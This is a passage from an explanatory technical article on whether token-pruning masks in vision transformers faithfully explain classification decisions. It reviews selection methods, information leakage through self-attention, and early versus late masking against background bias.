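# Token-selection masks in vision transformers as explanations: faithfulness to the model and agreement with human judgements of relevance

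## What is a token-selection mask, and when would it explain a decision?

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and processes all the tokens together to identify what the image shows. Because every token exchanges information with every other, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Some versions reduce this computation by dropping some tokens partway through, a technique called token pruning. A token-selection mask is a map of the image that marks each patch as kept or discarded.

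Researchers often lay the mask over the photograph and present it as an explanation. If the remaining patches cover a dog and the network answers "dog", the mask appears to show how the network reached its answer. To judge whether it does, a reader needs to know how information moves between patches before some are removed, and what the mask would have to get right to count as an explanation.

### From an image to a class

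*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, applying a network built for text to images with as few changes as possible. Cutting an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. Commonly, the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a matrix learned in training to produce the patch's token. It then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position, since the later layers would otherwise treat the tokens as unordered.

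Besides the 196 patch tokens, the model has a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and the model updates it with information from the patches as it processes the image.

All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in the standard "Base" model. Each block begins with self-attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query. The block adds the result to the original token, and a small feed-forward network then transforms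 each token separately. After a single block, the token for a patch of sky can already contain information about the bird beside it.

After the last block, a final layer computes the class from the class token alone. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that attention therefore has to carry content from the patch tokens into the class token, because only the patches differ between images. Some newer models work differently. For example, SigLIP 2, one of the models in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026), has no class token and instead pools the patch tokens through an extra attention step at the end.

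### What the mask records

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced DynamicViT, an early pruning model, in *Dynamic Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification*. Its mask is a list with one entry per patch, and every entry starts at 1. Before the 4th, 7th and 10th of the network's 12 blocks, a small added module scores the tokens, and the network permanently sets the entries of the lowest-scoring ones to 0. The class token always stays. Other models use other selection rules, such as the attention that each patch receives from the class token.

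The keep rate is the share of tokens kept at each pruning step. With a keep rate of 0.7 at each of three steps, 137 of the 196 patches remain after the first step, 96 after the second and 67 after the third. Blanking out the removed patches after each step gives three pictures, the last of which shows about a third of the photograph. Pruning reduced computation by 37% and lowered the underlying model's accuracy from 79.8% to 79.3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Rao and colleagues saw that the remaining patches were increasingly concentrated on the objects and took this as a sign of "better interpretability".

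Only some methods of reducing the number of tokens yield such a map. *Which Tokens to Use?* (Haurum, Escalera and colleagues, 2023) compares ten methods and separates pruning from merging, in which the network combines several tokens into one. A merged token represents several patches, so merging does not clearly divide patches into kept and discarded.

The usual alternative to a mask is a heatmap, which scores every pixel for importance and shows the scores as colours over the image. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) says that heatmaps look convincing and agree with human intuition, but that it is unsettled whether they reflect what the model did. *VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) argues that common heatmap methods don't guarantee that the model ignores low-scoring regions, so those regions may still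 have influenced the answer.

A pruning mask seems to close this gap, because its blank squares show which tokens the network stopped processing. That makes the mask look more direct than a heatmap, and Pan, Panda and colleagues (2021), in *IA-RED²*, even called their pruning method "inherently interpretable".

Pruning, however, removes a token only from later computation. A patch that DynamicViT discards before block 4 has already been through three rounds of self-attention, so other tokens may hold part of its content. The mask records exactly which tokens the network stopped processing, but without further evidence it does not show which parts of the image influenced the answer.

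### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to images. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which researchers often measure by its agreement with human judgements of relevance.

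A mask can be faithful to the model without agreeing with human judgements of relevance, and vice versa. In Waterbirds, a dataset for testing image classifiers, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. Suppose a classifier has learned to rely on the water. For a photograph of a waterbird at sea, a mask that keeps the waves and discards the bird would be faithful, though most people would find it absurd. If the mask kept the bird and discarded the waves instead, it would look right but misrepresent how the classifier made its decision.

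The supposition is realistic. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conventionally trained classifier got 97.0% of Waterbirds images right on average but only 63.7% in the hardest combination of bird and background. Someone trying to find that fault needs the faithful mask, even if it looks odd.

Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also hold that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, and that faithfulness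 comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

By that standard, much of the evidence researchers offer for pruning masks concerns the wrong property. Pan and colleagues supported their claim with pictures and by measuring how well the scores behind their masks matched the outlines of the objects. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 49.4%, against 46.4% for the model's raw attention. This measures agreement with people's idea of where the object is. If a classifier relied on the background, a perfectly faithful mask could score poorly.

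*Rényi Entropy* (2026), which proposes a new score for choosing tokens, still presents heatmaps that pick out a deer and a dragonfly from the first layer on as visual evidence that the score is reliable. The score may well be reliable as a guide to pruning. But *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a set of tests for explanations of text classifiers, had already pointed out that, in general, agreement with human markings does not establish whether the model relied on the marked part.

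### Three claims that a reader may take from a mask

"The mask explains the decision" can mean several things. In a follow-up on text models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, listed eight claims that someone might attach to a set of highlighted words, six of which a sensible reader could believe. For image masks, three claims do most of the work:

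- the kept patches suffice for the answer;
- the discarded patches did not matter;
- the kept patches are the reason for the answer.

The claim that the kept patches suffice is the easiest to check, by showing the model only those patches and seeing whether its output stays the same. This test of sufficiency is common in current work. For example, *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) turns a heatmap into a binary mask of the top 10% of patches and measures how well they preserve the original prediction. Wyatt and colleagues instead removed tokens inside the network. The prediction of DINOv3, a recent model, stayed the same for about 98% of images when the model kept only the quarter of tokens that most influenced it.

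Such figures give little reason to prefer one mask over another, because many masks can pass a sufficiency test. DINOv3's predictions also held up well when Wyatt and colleagues chose the tokens at random. In the older experiments of Rao and colleagues, a model that dropped tokens at random still reached 77.5% accuracy, less than two points below learned selection with the same amount of computation.

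Sufficiency also does not show that the discarded patches did not matter. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of an image with two dogs. A mask that keeps one dog is sufficient for the answer "dog". If that dog is erased from the full image, the answer is still "dog", because the other dog is in the part that the mask discarded.

The kept patches are not necessary here, because removing them does not change the output. A test for sufficiency keeps only the selected region, while a test for necessity removes it, and the two tests can pick out very different regions. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, looked for both kinds of region in a photograph of a seal. The smallest sufficient region contained parts of the face and whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident on it, though a person would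 have had trouble recognising the animal. The smallest region whose removal stopped the classifier from recognising the seal was much larger.

Even if the kept patches are necessary for the answer, the discarded patches may have affected it by influencing which patches the network kept. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the content of the discarded patches, rerun the whole model, including the selection step, and find that the answer stays the same.

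The strongest claim is that the kept patches are the reason for the decision. This requires that their content determined the decision, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue does not follow even when the classifying part of the model never received the rest of the input. They consider models with two parts, a selector that chooses pieces of the input and a predictor that classifies from them. The selector may itself determine the class. In the bird example, it could identify a waterbird from the water and then pass on a few patches of plumage that reliably lead the predictor to the same answer. The plumage would be sufficient and the predictor would depend on it, but the decision would have been based on the water. Ruling this out requires evidence about what the selector responds to and whether its choice of patches already encodes the answer.

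### Masks made during the computation and masks fitted afterwards

Two different procedures can produce the same binary mask. DynamicViT and IA-RED² make their masks during classification and predict the class from the tokens that remain. Aniraj and colleagues apply the mask earlier, before the predictor has processed anything, so the discarded patches can affect the prediction only through the selector's choice.

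Other masks come from a second program run on a finished model. Nalmpantis and colleagues, for example, leave the classifier unchanged and train small additional networks that use its internal states to select which patches to hide. The networks learn to hide as many patches as possible while keeping the classifier's probabilities for all classes within a set distance of the original ones. The method replaces each hidden patch with a learned vector instead of a black square, because a black square would also be information to a vision transformer.

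A mask from the model's own computation shows which tokens the network dropped, but leaves unclear what they had already passed on and what guided the choice. With a fitted mask, the model made its original decision on the whole image, without dropping any tokens. The fitting procedure aims at sufficiency and can check for it, but the mask describes a second run on an altered image, and the discarded patches may have contributed a good deal to the original decision.

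For text at least, Jacovi and Goldberg nevertheless prefer that the model decide first and a selector then find a part of the input that leads the same model to the same decision. This way, the selector cannot have steered the decision, and the part it finds is verified evidence for the decision. They do not claim that this part is all the evidence the model used.

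## How does a vision transformer choose which patches to keep?

Most pruning methods, like DynamicViT, score the remaining tokens at set depths in the network and drop the ones with the lowest scores. The methods differ in the source of the scores and in the training objective, and both affect what a reader may conclude from a patch being in the mask.

### One image, several masks

The most common schedule, according to Haurum and colleagues, prunes at three stages that divide the network into four equal parts. If an image has P patches and the keep rate is r, about P × rˢ patches remain after stage s. In the earlier DynamicViT example, which goes from 196 patches to 137, 96 and 67, the patches leave the network at very different depths:

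| Patches | Number | Blocks that processed them |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped at stage 1 | 59 | 3 |
| Dropped at stage 2 | 41 | 6 |
| Dropped at stage 3 | 29 | 9 |
| Never dropped | 67 | 12 |

The first and last of the three masks therefore differ on 70 of the 196 patches. The last mask does not distinguish the 29 patches discarded at stage 3 from the 59 discarded at stage 1, although the 29 went through three quarters of the network. Anyone who shows a single mask has chosen a stage. For example, Pan and colleagues took the heatmaps in their main visual comparison from the second of three stages.

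### Selection by attention

The simplest rule, Top-K, keeps the patches that the class token attends to most. Liang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Patches are What You Need*, justify it by looking at how the class token collects information. For the class token alone, the self-attention formula becomes

x_class = softmax(q_class Kᵀ/√d) V = a · V

where q_class is the class token's query. Each entry aᵢ is the weight of token i in the sum, so Liang and colleagues consider it "natural to assume" that aᵢ indicates the token's importance. A block has several attention heads, which run this computation in parallel with different learned weights. Averaging aᵢ over the heads gives one score per token, and Top-K keeps the k tokens with the highest scores.

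The model learns attention weights that help it classify, and Top-K reuses them to rank patches, although the model wasn't trained to select this particular set. Liang and colleagues applied Top-K to an already trained model, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer by Touvron and colleagues. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.8% to 78.5% at a keep rate of 0.7, and to 73.8% at 0.5, so the low-ranked tokens had mattered for some images. Models trained with pruning reached 79.4% and 78.4% at the same keep rates, but they had learned to classify without the dropped tokens, so their masks describe the retrained models and not the original one.

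Attention is an especially doubtful guide to which patches matter in the early layers. *Rényi Entropy* argues that the class token has not yet gathered enough information there to rank the patches. In *Putting Registers to Work*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) pruned a trained classifier at one layer at a time, without retraining. In the earliest layers, selecting patches by attention greatly reduced accuracy. Keeping patches spaced evenly across the image, regardless of content, preserved more of it. Their attention score averaged the attention from all tokens, so the result does not apply directly to the class token's attention, but it shows that a patch can rank low in attention and still be needed later.

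Top-K is nevertheless hard to beat as a way to save computation. Haurum and colleagues trained ten methods under the same conditions on four datasets. At keep rates of 0.5 to 0.9, Top-K was the best 36% of the time and among the best three 83% of the time.

EViT, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, makes the same selection but combines the remaining tokens into a single fused token, which it appends to the kept ones. The fused token is a sum of the remaining tokens, each weighted by its attention from the class token. They argue that the background may still contribute to the prediction, and that a large object may cover more patches than the keep rate allows. At a keep rate of 0.7, the fused token raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.5%. At 0.25, Haurum and colleagues found gains of up to two points over plain Top-K.

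In Liang and colleagues' pictures of EViT masks, the masked squares are the patches that went into the fused token. The network therefore kept processing their content in blended form, although the masking makes them look discarded.

*Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers* (Fayyaz, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) changes both the score and the cut-off. Its method, ATS, multiplies each token's attention weight by the magnitude of its value vector, because a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to the class token however much attention it receives. ATS then rescales the scores to add up to one.

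ATS lays the scores end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that each token occupies a stretch as long as its score. It then marks K evenly spaced points on the line and keeps the tokens on which they fall, instead of taking the top of this ranking. If four tokens have scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.04, and K is 4, the points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Three of them fall on the first token and one on the second, so ATS keeps two tokens and drops two. ATS keeps few tokens when one score dominates and most of them when the scores are even, so the number of kept patches varies from image to image. Fayyaz and colleagues applied the method at nine consecutive stages, which gives nine masks for each image.

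Sampling is meant to preserve variety. Similar tokens divide the class token's attention between them, so each may score too low for Top-K even if one of them would be useful later in the network. With ATS, the chance that at least one survives depends roughly on their combined score, but which one survives depends on where the sampling points fall. Fayyaz and colleagues saw that, on images with plain backgrounds, the kept patches covered the object and were scattered thinly and evenly over the background. Those background patches are samples of a larger region, so it would be a mistake to read each one as evidence for the class.

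In the ATS paper's experiments, sampling was more accurate than Top-K at the same amount of computation. Haurum and colleagues could not confirm this in general, since ATS did very well on one of their four datasets but was about average on the other three.

### Selection learned from the task

DynamicViT trains a small added network to score tokens instead of using attention scores. At each stage, this network computes a short description of every token and an average description of all the tokens that remain. It combines the two to output a probability of keeping each token, so a patch's score depends on the rest of the image as well as on the patch itself.

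Such a selector is hard to train because neural networks learn by calculating how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A slight change in a score usually leaves the keep-or-drop decision, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Rao and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise to the scores for "keep" and "drop" and picks the option with the higher total. This is equivalent to drawing a decision with the predicted probabilities. The calculation of weight changes then treats the choice as if it were a smooth function of the scores.

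During training, the dropped tokens stay in memory because the hardware processes images in batches and the number of dropped tokens varies between images. Rao and colleagues prevent a dropped token from influencing the others by setting its weight in their attention to exactly zero. Replacing the token with zeros would not have the same effect, because the softmax gives even an all-zero token some weight.

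The full loss is

L = L_cls + 0.5 L_KL + 0.5 L_distill + 2 L_ratio

L_cls penalises wrong classes, and L_ratio penalises keeping a larger or smaller share of tokens than the target. L_KL compares the pruned model's class probabilities with the original model's, and L_distill does the same for the tokens that remain at the end. After training, selection is no longer random, and the model keeps exactly the target number of tokens, choosing those with the highest keep probabilities.

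L_KL comes closest to rewarding sufficiency, because it favours kept sets that reproduce the original model's output. However, training also adjusts the rest of the network, so the pruned model can reach the same output in a different way. The two terms that compare the pruned model with the original also made little difference to accuracy, which fell from 79.3% to 79.2% when Rao and colleagues left them both out. Selection by class-token attention reached 78.1% with the same amount of computation.

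The learned selector was less reliable under heavier pruning. At a keep rate of 0.25, Haurum and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy of 60.3% for DynamicViT and 72.9% for Top-K, though they trained DynamicViT without the L_KL and L_distill loss terms.

A more recent method, *Token Cropr* (Bergner, Lippert and Mahendran, 2025), trains the scores on the task through a second, temporary classifier. Each pruning step has a learned query vector, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the query. This is a simplified form of cross-attention, in which a query from outside the image attends to the image's tokens. During training, the scores also weight an average of the tokens, from which the temporary classifier predicts the class. Weight on uninformative patches makes the average less useful, so training shifts the weight towards patches that help. Training the temporary classifier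 does not adjust the main network. Afterwards, Bergner and colleagues remove this classifier and keep only the query.

The kept patches are therefore those that were useful to a classifier that plays no part in the final answer. They are also useful to the main network. A large vision transformer's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.3% with Token Cropr, and to 83.8% when patches were dropped at random. It fell to 76.4% when Bergner and colleagues reversed the ranking and dropped the highest-scoring patches first. These results are good evidence that, on average, the scores reflect something the network needs, but they do not establish that the scores are right for any single image.

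In those experiments, an option named Last Layer Fusion returned all the dropped patches to their places before the final block, so that the retained tokens could exchange information with them again. A "discarded" patch therefore skipped only part of the network. Without this option, the same model drops eight patches after each of its first 23 blocks, until 12 of the 196 remain, which produces 23 masks for one image.

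### IA-RED²: a reward for using few patches

Unlike most work on pruning, IA-RED² presents its masks as explanations as well as a way to save computation. For images, Pan and colleagues divide the 12 blocks of a DeiT model into three groups of four and place a selector, which they call a "multi-head interpreter", at the start of each group.

Each selector contains a policy token, a learned vector that is the same for every image and serves only to score patches. The "informative score" of patch i in group j is

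Iᵢⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ σ(F_qʰ(xᵢ) · F_kʰ(pⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the patch's token and pⱼ is the policy token. F_qʰ and F_kʰ are learned linear transformations for head h, σ maps the dot product of their outputs to the range from 0 to 1, and the score is the average over H heads. If the score is below 0.5, the network permanently drops the patch. The keep rate is not fixed, so the number of kept patches depends on the image.

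The first selector acts before tokens have exchanged any information, so a patch it drops cannot pass information to later blocks. In practice, it drops hardly any patches. In the examples Pan and colleagues show, the second selector, which acts after tokens have exchanged information through four blocks, removes most of the background, and the third leaves mainly parts of the object.

Training gives the selector a reward for each set of decisions u:

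R(u) = 1 − (kept share)² if the predicted class is correct, and −τ if it is wrong

The reward for a correct answer is 0 if the selector keeps all the patches, 0.51 if it keeps 70% of them, 0.75 if it keeps half, and 0.99 if it keeps a tenth. The penalty for a wrong answer, τ, determines how much accuracy the selector should risk for a smaller mask. With τ at 1.5, a model that is right 80% of the time using 70% of the patches gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.51 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.108. A model that is right 75% of the time using half of the patches gets 0.1875, so training would move the selector towards the smaller mask. When Pan and colleagues raised τ from 0.5 to 1.5, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.1% and computation rose by about a third. The size of the mask therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of τ.

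"Correct" here means that the prediction matches the dataset label, regardless of what the original model would have predicted. If the prediction is wrong, the reward is −τ no matter which patches the selector kept. Training therefore doesn't favor patches that explain a mistake well over patches that explain it badly, although mistakes are often what people most want explained.

Keep-or-drop decisions provide no gradient for training, so Pan and colleagues train the selectors with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method from reinforcement learning. It treats each score as the probability of keeping the patch, draws a random set of decisions, and compares their reward with the reward for applying the 0.5 threshold. Training then makes the random decisions more likely if they did better than the threshold and less likely if they did worse. Because the reward is a single number for the whole set,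 the effect of an individual patch can be estimated only by averaging over many trials.

Pan and colleagues train the selectors one group at a time. They first train the selector of group 1 for 10 epochs (passes through the training images) while the later selectors keep every patch. They then freeze that selector and train the blocks of all three groups for 20 epochs to adapt them to the missing patches. They repeat both steps for group 2, training the blocks of groups 2 and 3, and then for group 3. They hoped that the early selectors would keep all the necessary context and that the later ones could focus on parts of objects, since by then every token would contain information from the whole image. Training the blocks is optional. When they trained only the selectors on the larger DeiT-B, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.3%.

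They turn the scores into an explanation by setting the scores of removed patches to zero, arranging all the scores in their original positions and enlarging the grid to the size of the image. Each group yields one heatmap, which they interpret as showing what was redundant for that part of the network. They infer from the training objective that the selector learns which regions are crucial for the prediction, and cite the pictures and overlap scores described earlier as support.

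Some of their other results make this reading less convincing. If the selectors found the crucial regions, dropping patches at random should do much worse. On DeiT-S, over four runs, random dropping reached an average accuracy of 78.4% and IA-RED² 79.0%. In a video test with a single selector acting on the input, random dropping had a lower error rate than IA-RED², 34.3% against 35.3%. Pan and colleagues suspected that video is so repetitive that a model can do without almost any given patch. If so, there is little reason to call the kept patches crucial.

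Many kept and dropped patches also have similar scores. On DeiT-B, a threshold of 0.50 gave 80.9% accuracy with 11.8 billion operations per image. Raising the threshold to 0.52 cut computation to 4.9 billion operations and accuracy to 63.7%. Lowering it to 0.48 increased computation to 16.5 billion operations, close to the unpruned model's 16.8 billion. Many patches must therefore have scores within 0.02 of the 0.50 threshold. The binary mask doesn't show how close these scores are, since it records a patch scoring 0.49 only as dropped and one scoring 0.51 only as kept.

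In an appendix, Pan and colleagues report that they also trained the selectors with a version of the Gumbel method instead of REINFORCE. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 78.8% against 79.1%, but in most cases the high scores fell on the background, so they discarded the high-scoring patches instead of the low-scoring ones. Evidently they decided which end of the scale was informative from the position of the objects, not from the score itself. This is a reasonable way to build an efficient model, but it uses people's idea of what matters to interpret a score that is supposed to show what matters to the model.

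### What the training objectives omit

The objectives used to train these masks reward correct classification, small numbers of tokens and, in DynamicViT, agreement with the unpruned model. None of them measures how much each patch influenced the decision. Training therefore does not penalise a mask for dropping a patch that had already affected the answer, or for keeping one that made no difference. Masks fitted to a finished model, such as those of Nalmpantis and colleagues, at least target that model's own output.

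A fixed keep rate sets the size of the mask in advance. The last mask in the example above always shows 67 patches, whether the decision depended on 10 or 150.

Accuracy also cannot identify the mask that is most faithful to the model, because different ways of choosing patches give similar scores. Cao and colleagues trained several methods on the same vision transformer so that half of the patches reached the last block. The unpruned model scored 83.6% on ImageNet. ATS scored 82.9%, Top-K and DynamicViT 83.0%, EViT 83.1% and Token Cropr 83.2%. Random dropping, which ignores the image's content, scored 82.0%, only 1.2 points below the best of these methods.

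The best choice of patches also depends on the task. When Cao and colleagues compared selection rules on trained models, the rule that reduced object detection performance the least was among the worse ones for segmentation, which assigns a class to every part of the image. Their method therefore learns a separate scoring token for each task. In one example, it kept patches spread across the image for segmentation but more patches around the objects for detection. Patches kept this way reflect what is useful for a task in general, which is not the same as what drove a particular decision.

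Haurum and colleagues state in their limitations that they did not investigate how interpretable the ten methods are. They also left IA-RED² out of the comparison because it would have required substantial changes to their training procedure.

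## Does discarding a patch remove its content from the decision?

By the time a pruning model drops a token, self-attention may already have copied part of its content into other tokens. Because of this information leakage, a mask can show a patch as discarded even though its content helped decide the answer.

### A leak with three patches

Suppose an image has only three patches, showing a bird's head, its wing and some water. Each token has two numbers. The first measures plumage, and the second is positive for water and negative for land. The water token starts at (0, 1), and the table shows where the other tokens start. One attention layer adds a weighted average of the three patch tokens to each token. To keep the arithmetic short, the values are the tokens themselves and no token attends to the class token.

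| Token | Start | Weight on head | Weight on wing | Weight on water | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Head | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (1.8, 0.2) |
| Wing | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | (1.7, 0.3) |

The network now drops the water patch, so the mask shows only the head and the wing. But the class token's second number is 0.3, all of it from the water, and the kept patches also hold some of the water's content. If the class token attends equally to the head and the wing in the next layer, its second number rises to 0.55, so the evidence for water grows even after the water patch is dropped.

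If the background is forest instead, its token is (0, −1). With the same attention weights, the class token's second number ends at −0.55. A final layer that classifies by this number would output "waterbird" for the first image and "landbird" for the second, although both masks show the same two bird patches.

In the first layer, each patch's contribution can still be calculated exactly. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) show in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* that the output of attention is a sum with one term per token, even with several attention heads. Each term belongs to a single patch only if its token contains only that patch's content. After one block of an ordinary vision transformer, each token mixes content from different patches, and the feed-forward network has applied a non-linear function to that mixture, so the contributions no longer separate cleanly.

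Their own architecture, HiT, avoids the mixing because patch tokens never attend to one another. Only the class token collects information through attention, and it skips the feed-forward network, so the score for a class is a sum of one contribution per patch and layer. Patches are still not fully independent. The attention weights must add up to one, and the class token's later queries depend on what it has already collected, so changing one patch can alter the weight of another. HiT also averages neighbouring tokens in its deeper layers, which improves its accuracy but makes the map coarser.

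Some pruning methods are designed to keep information from discarded patches. EViT merges the pruned tokens into one fused token, and Haurum and colleagues list several other methods that do the same. In the three-patch example, such a method would append a token made from the water patch, and the class token could attend to it in every later layer.

### Masking before the first block

Early masking removes patches before any tokens have exchanged information, which prevents the leak. Late masking removes or down-weights tokens after this exchange, so pruning partway through the network is a form of late masking.

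Aniraj and colleagues implement early masking in their two-stage model, iFAM, by adding a matrix M to the attention formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V, where Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if sᵢ = 0 or sⱼ = 0, and Mᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise

Here sᵢ is the mask's entry for token i, 1 if the token is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The softmax exponentiates each attention score, and the exponential of −∞ is zero, so a dropped token gets a weight of exactly zero and the weights of the kept tokens still add up to one. The condition on sⱼ prevents kept tokens from attending to dropped ones, and the condition on sᵢ prevents dropped tokens from collecting information.

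In the three-patch example, the class token's weights on the head and the wing would become 0.57 and 0.43, and its second number would be 0 whatever the background. DynamicViT also sets the attention weights of dropped tokens to zero during training, but only from the 4th block on, whereas iFAM's predictor applies the mask in every block.

### How much background gets through a late mask

Measuring the leak requires images in which the background would push the model towards a wrong answer. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, trained classifiers on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, most of which have typical habitats. They then tested the classifiers on the CUB test birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The iFAM paper calls this test set Waterbird200. The model must identify the species,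 rather than choose between two classes as in the Waterbirds task described earlier.

The masks came from a separate network trained on human-drawn outlines to separate bird from background. Even on the unfamiliar backgrounds, its masks scored 92% on a measure of overlap with the outlines. Early masking blanked out the background in the image. In late masking, a vision transformer processed the whole image, and the background tokens were then set to zero at the end. The experimenters trained a separate classifier for each condition.

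With the whole network trained, accuracy on the original photographs was 89.4% without a mask, 90.7% with late masking and 91.4% with early masking. On Waterbird200, where only the background was changed, accuracy was 68.4%, 74.8% and 88.8%. Although the late mask hid nearly all of the background, accuracy with late masking fell by 16 points, compared with less than three points with early masking.

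When Aniraj and colleagues froze the network and trained only the final classification layer, accuracy was 76.6% with late masking, the same as with no masking, and 86.9% with early masking. The background information was therefore already in the bird's tokens or the class token before this training. They also tested the frozen model trained on unmasked photographs with the background blanked out only at test time. Its accuracy rose by about six points, to 83.0%, so the background had been causing errors.

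The size of the gap depends on which tokens the final layer reads. The figures of 74.8% and 88.8% are for a final layer that reads both the class token and the average of the patch tokens. When it read only the patch tokens, late masking reached 84.5% and early masking 89.2%. When it read only the class token, they reached 80.5% and 88.6%. Early masking was better in all three cases, by between 4.7 and 14 points.

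These figures also don't give the size of the leak in a typical pruning model, because the late mask acted after the last block. Pruning models usually drop their first tokens after three of twelve blocks, when less mixing has taken place. The experimenters wanted to test an intermediate depth but could not find settings at which the vision transformer trained stably. They were able to test one in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network in which each position collects information from a neighbourhood that grows with depth. For the medium-sized version, accuracy was 78.4% with the mask after the last stage, 80.0% with the mask one stage earlier, and 87.0% with the mask on the image. Moving the mask one stage earlier therefore recovered little of the loss. A vision transformer may behave differently, since its tokens can exchange information across the whole image from the first block.

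Pruning models may learn to use leaked content for the same reason. Training favours whatever improves classification on the training images, and the background in ordinary photographs often helps.

### Early masks that the model learns itself

iFAM learns its masks from class labels and general assumptions about what object parts look like, whereas the 2023 experiments used human outlines to train the mask-making network. iFAM's first stage, the selector, is based on an earlier model, PDiscoFormer. The selector processes the whole image and assigns each patch to the background or to one of K parts, such as a bird's head or wing. iFAM then creates a binary mask that keeps all the parts and drops the background. The second stage, the predictor, is another vision transformer that classifies the image from the kept patches only. The two stages train together, so training also adjusts the selector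 to reduce classification errors.

PDiscoFormer on its own is a late-masking model, because it applies its part maps to tokens that already contain information from the whole image. On Waterbird200 it scored 76.0%, 76.8% and 75.8% with 4, 8 and 16 parts. For the same numbers of parts, iFAM scored 86.1%, 86.2% and 86.2%, less than three points below the early masks that required human outlines. On the original photographs iFAM was one to two points better than PDiscoFormer, so most of its advantage appeared when the background was misleading.

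The improvement extends beyond birds. One test built from ImageNet photographs compares accuracy on objects placed on backgrounds from their own class and from a random class. With random-class backgrounds, accuracy fell by 6.0 points for DINOv2, a standard vision transformer of the same size, and by 2.4 points for iFAM. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was almost equal, at 84.6% and 84.3%.

iFAM differs from PDiscoFormer in more than the timing of the mask, however, since it also has a second network and a binary mask. Aniraj and colleagues changed or removed individual components of the four-part version to see which ones mattered. Besides Waterbird200, they used MetaShift, a task of telling cats from dogs. Most training photographs show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, but all the test photographs are indoors.

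| Version of iFAM | Waterbird200 accuracy | MetaShift accuracy, harder group |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft masks instead of binary ones | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| No separate classification loss for the selector | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Predictor frozen during training | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No second stage | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Removing the second stage turns iFAM back into a late-masking model and lowers its Waterbird200 score by about ten points. Having one fewer network to train could explain some of that loss but is unlikely to explain most of it, because the version with a frozen predictor still scored 83.7%, nearly eight points above the single-stage model.

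Soft masks, which give every patch a weight between 0 and 1, could also let background content affect the decision. Here they reduced performance by only 0.4 points on Waterbird200 and 2.3 on MetaShift. This is a weak test, because PDiscoFormer's training already pushes the weights close to 0 or 1. Background content could have more effect under a mask with more intermediate weights.

The part-shaping losses encourage the selector to find coherent parts that recur across images. Without them, the selector learns only from how well its masks support classification, much like the selectors in many pruning models. Removing these losses lowered accuracy by six points on Waterbird200 and by more than nine on MetaShift, even though the predictor still had no access to the discarded patches. Early masking prevents the predictor from using discarded patches, but it helps little if the selector keeps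 misleading ones. Such a selector may even encode the class in its choice of patches, a problem discussed in a later section.

Early masking also loses the main benefit of pruning, which is reduced computation. The selector has to process the complete image first, so iFAM needs an estimated 22.8 billion operations for an image of 196 patches when it keeps 30% of them, compared with 17.5 billion for a standard model of the same size.

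### The background can still affect what is kept

iFAM guarantees that, for a fixed mask, changing the hidden patches does not change the predictor's output. But the selector takes the whole image as input, so the background can still influence the decision by changing which patches the selector keeps.

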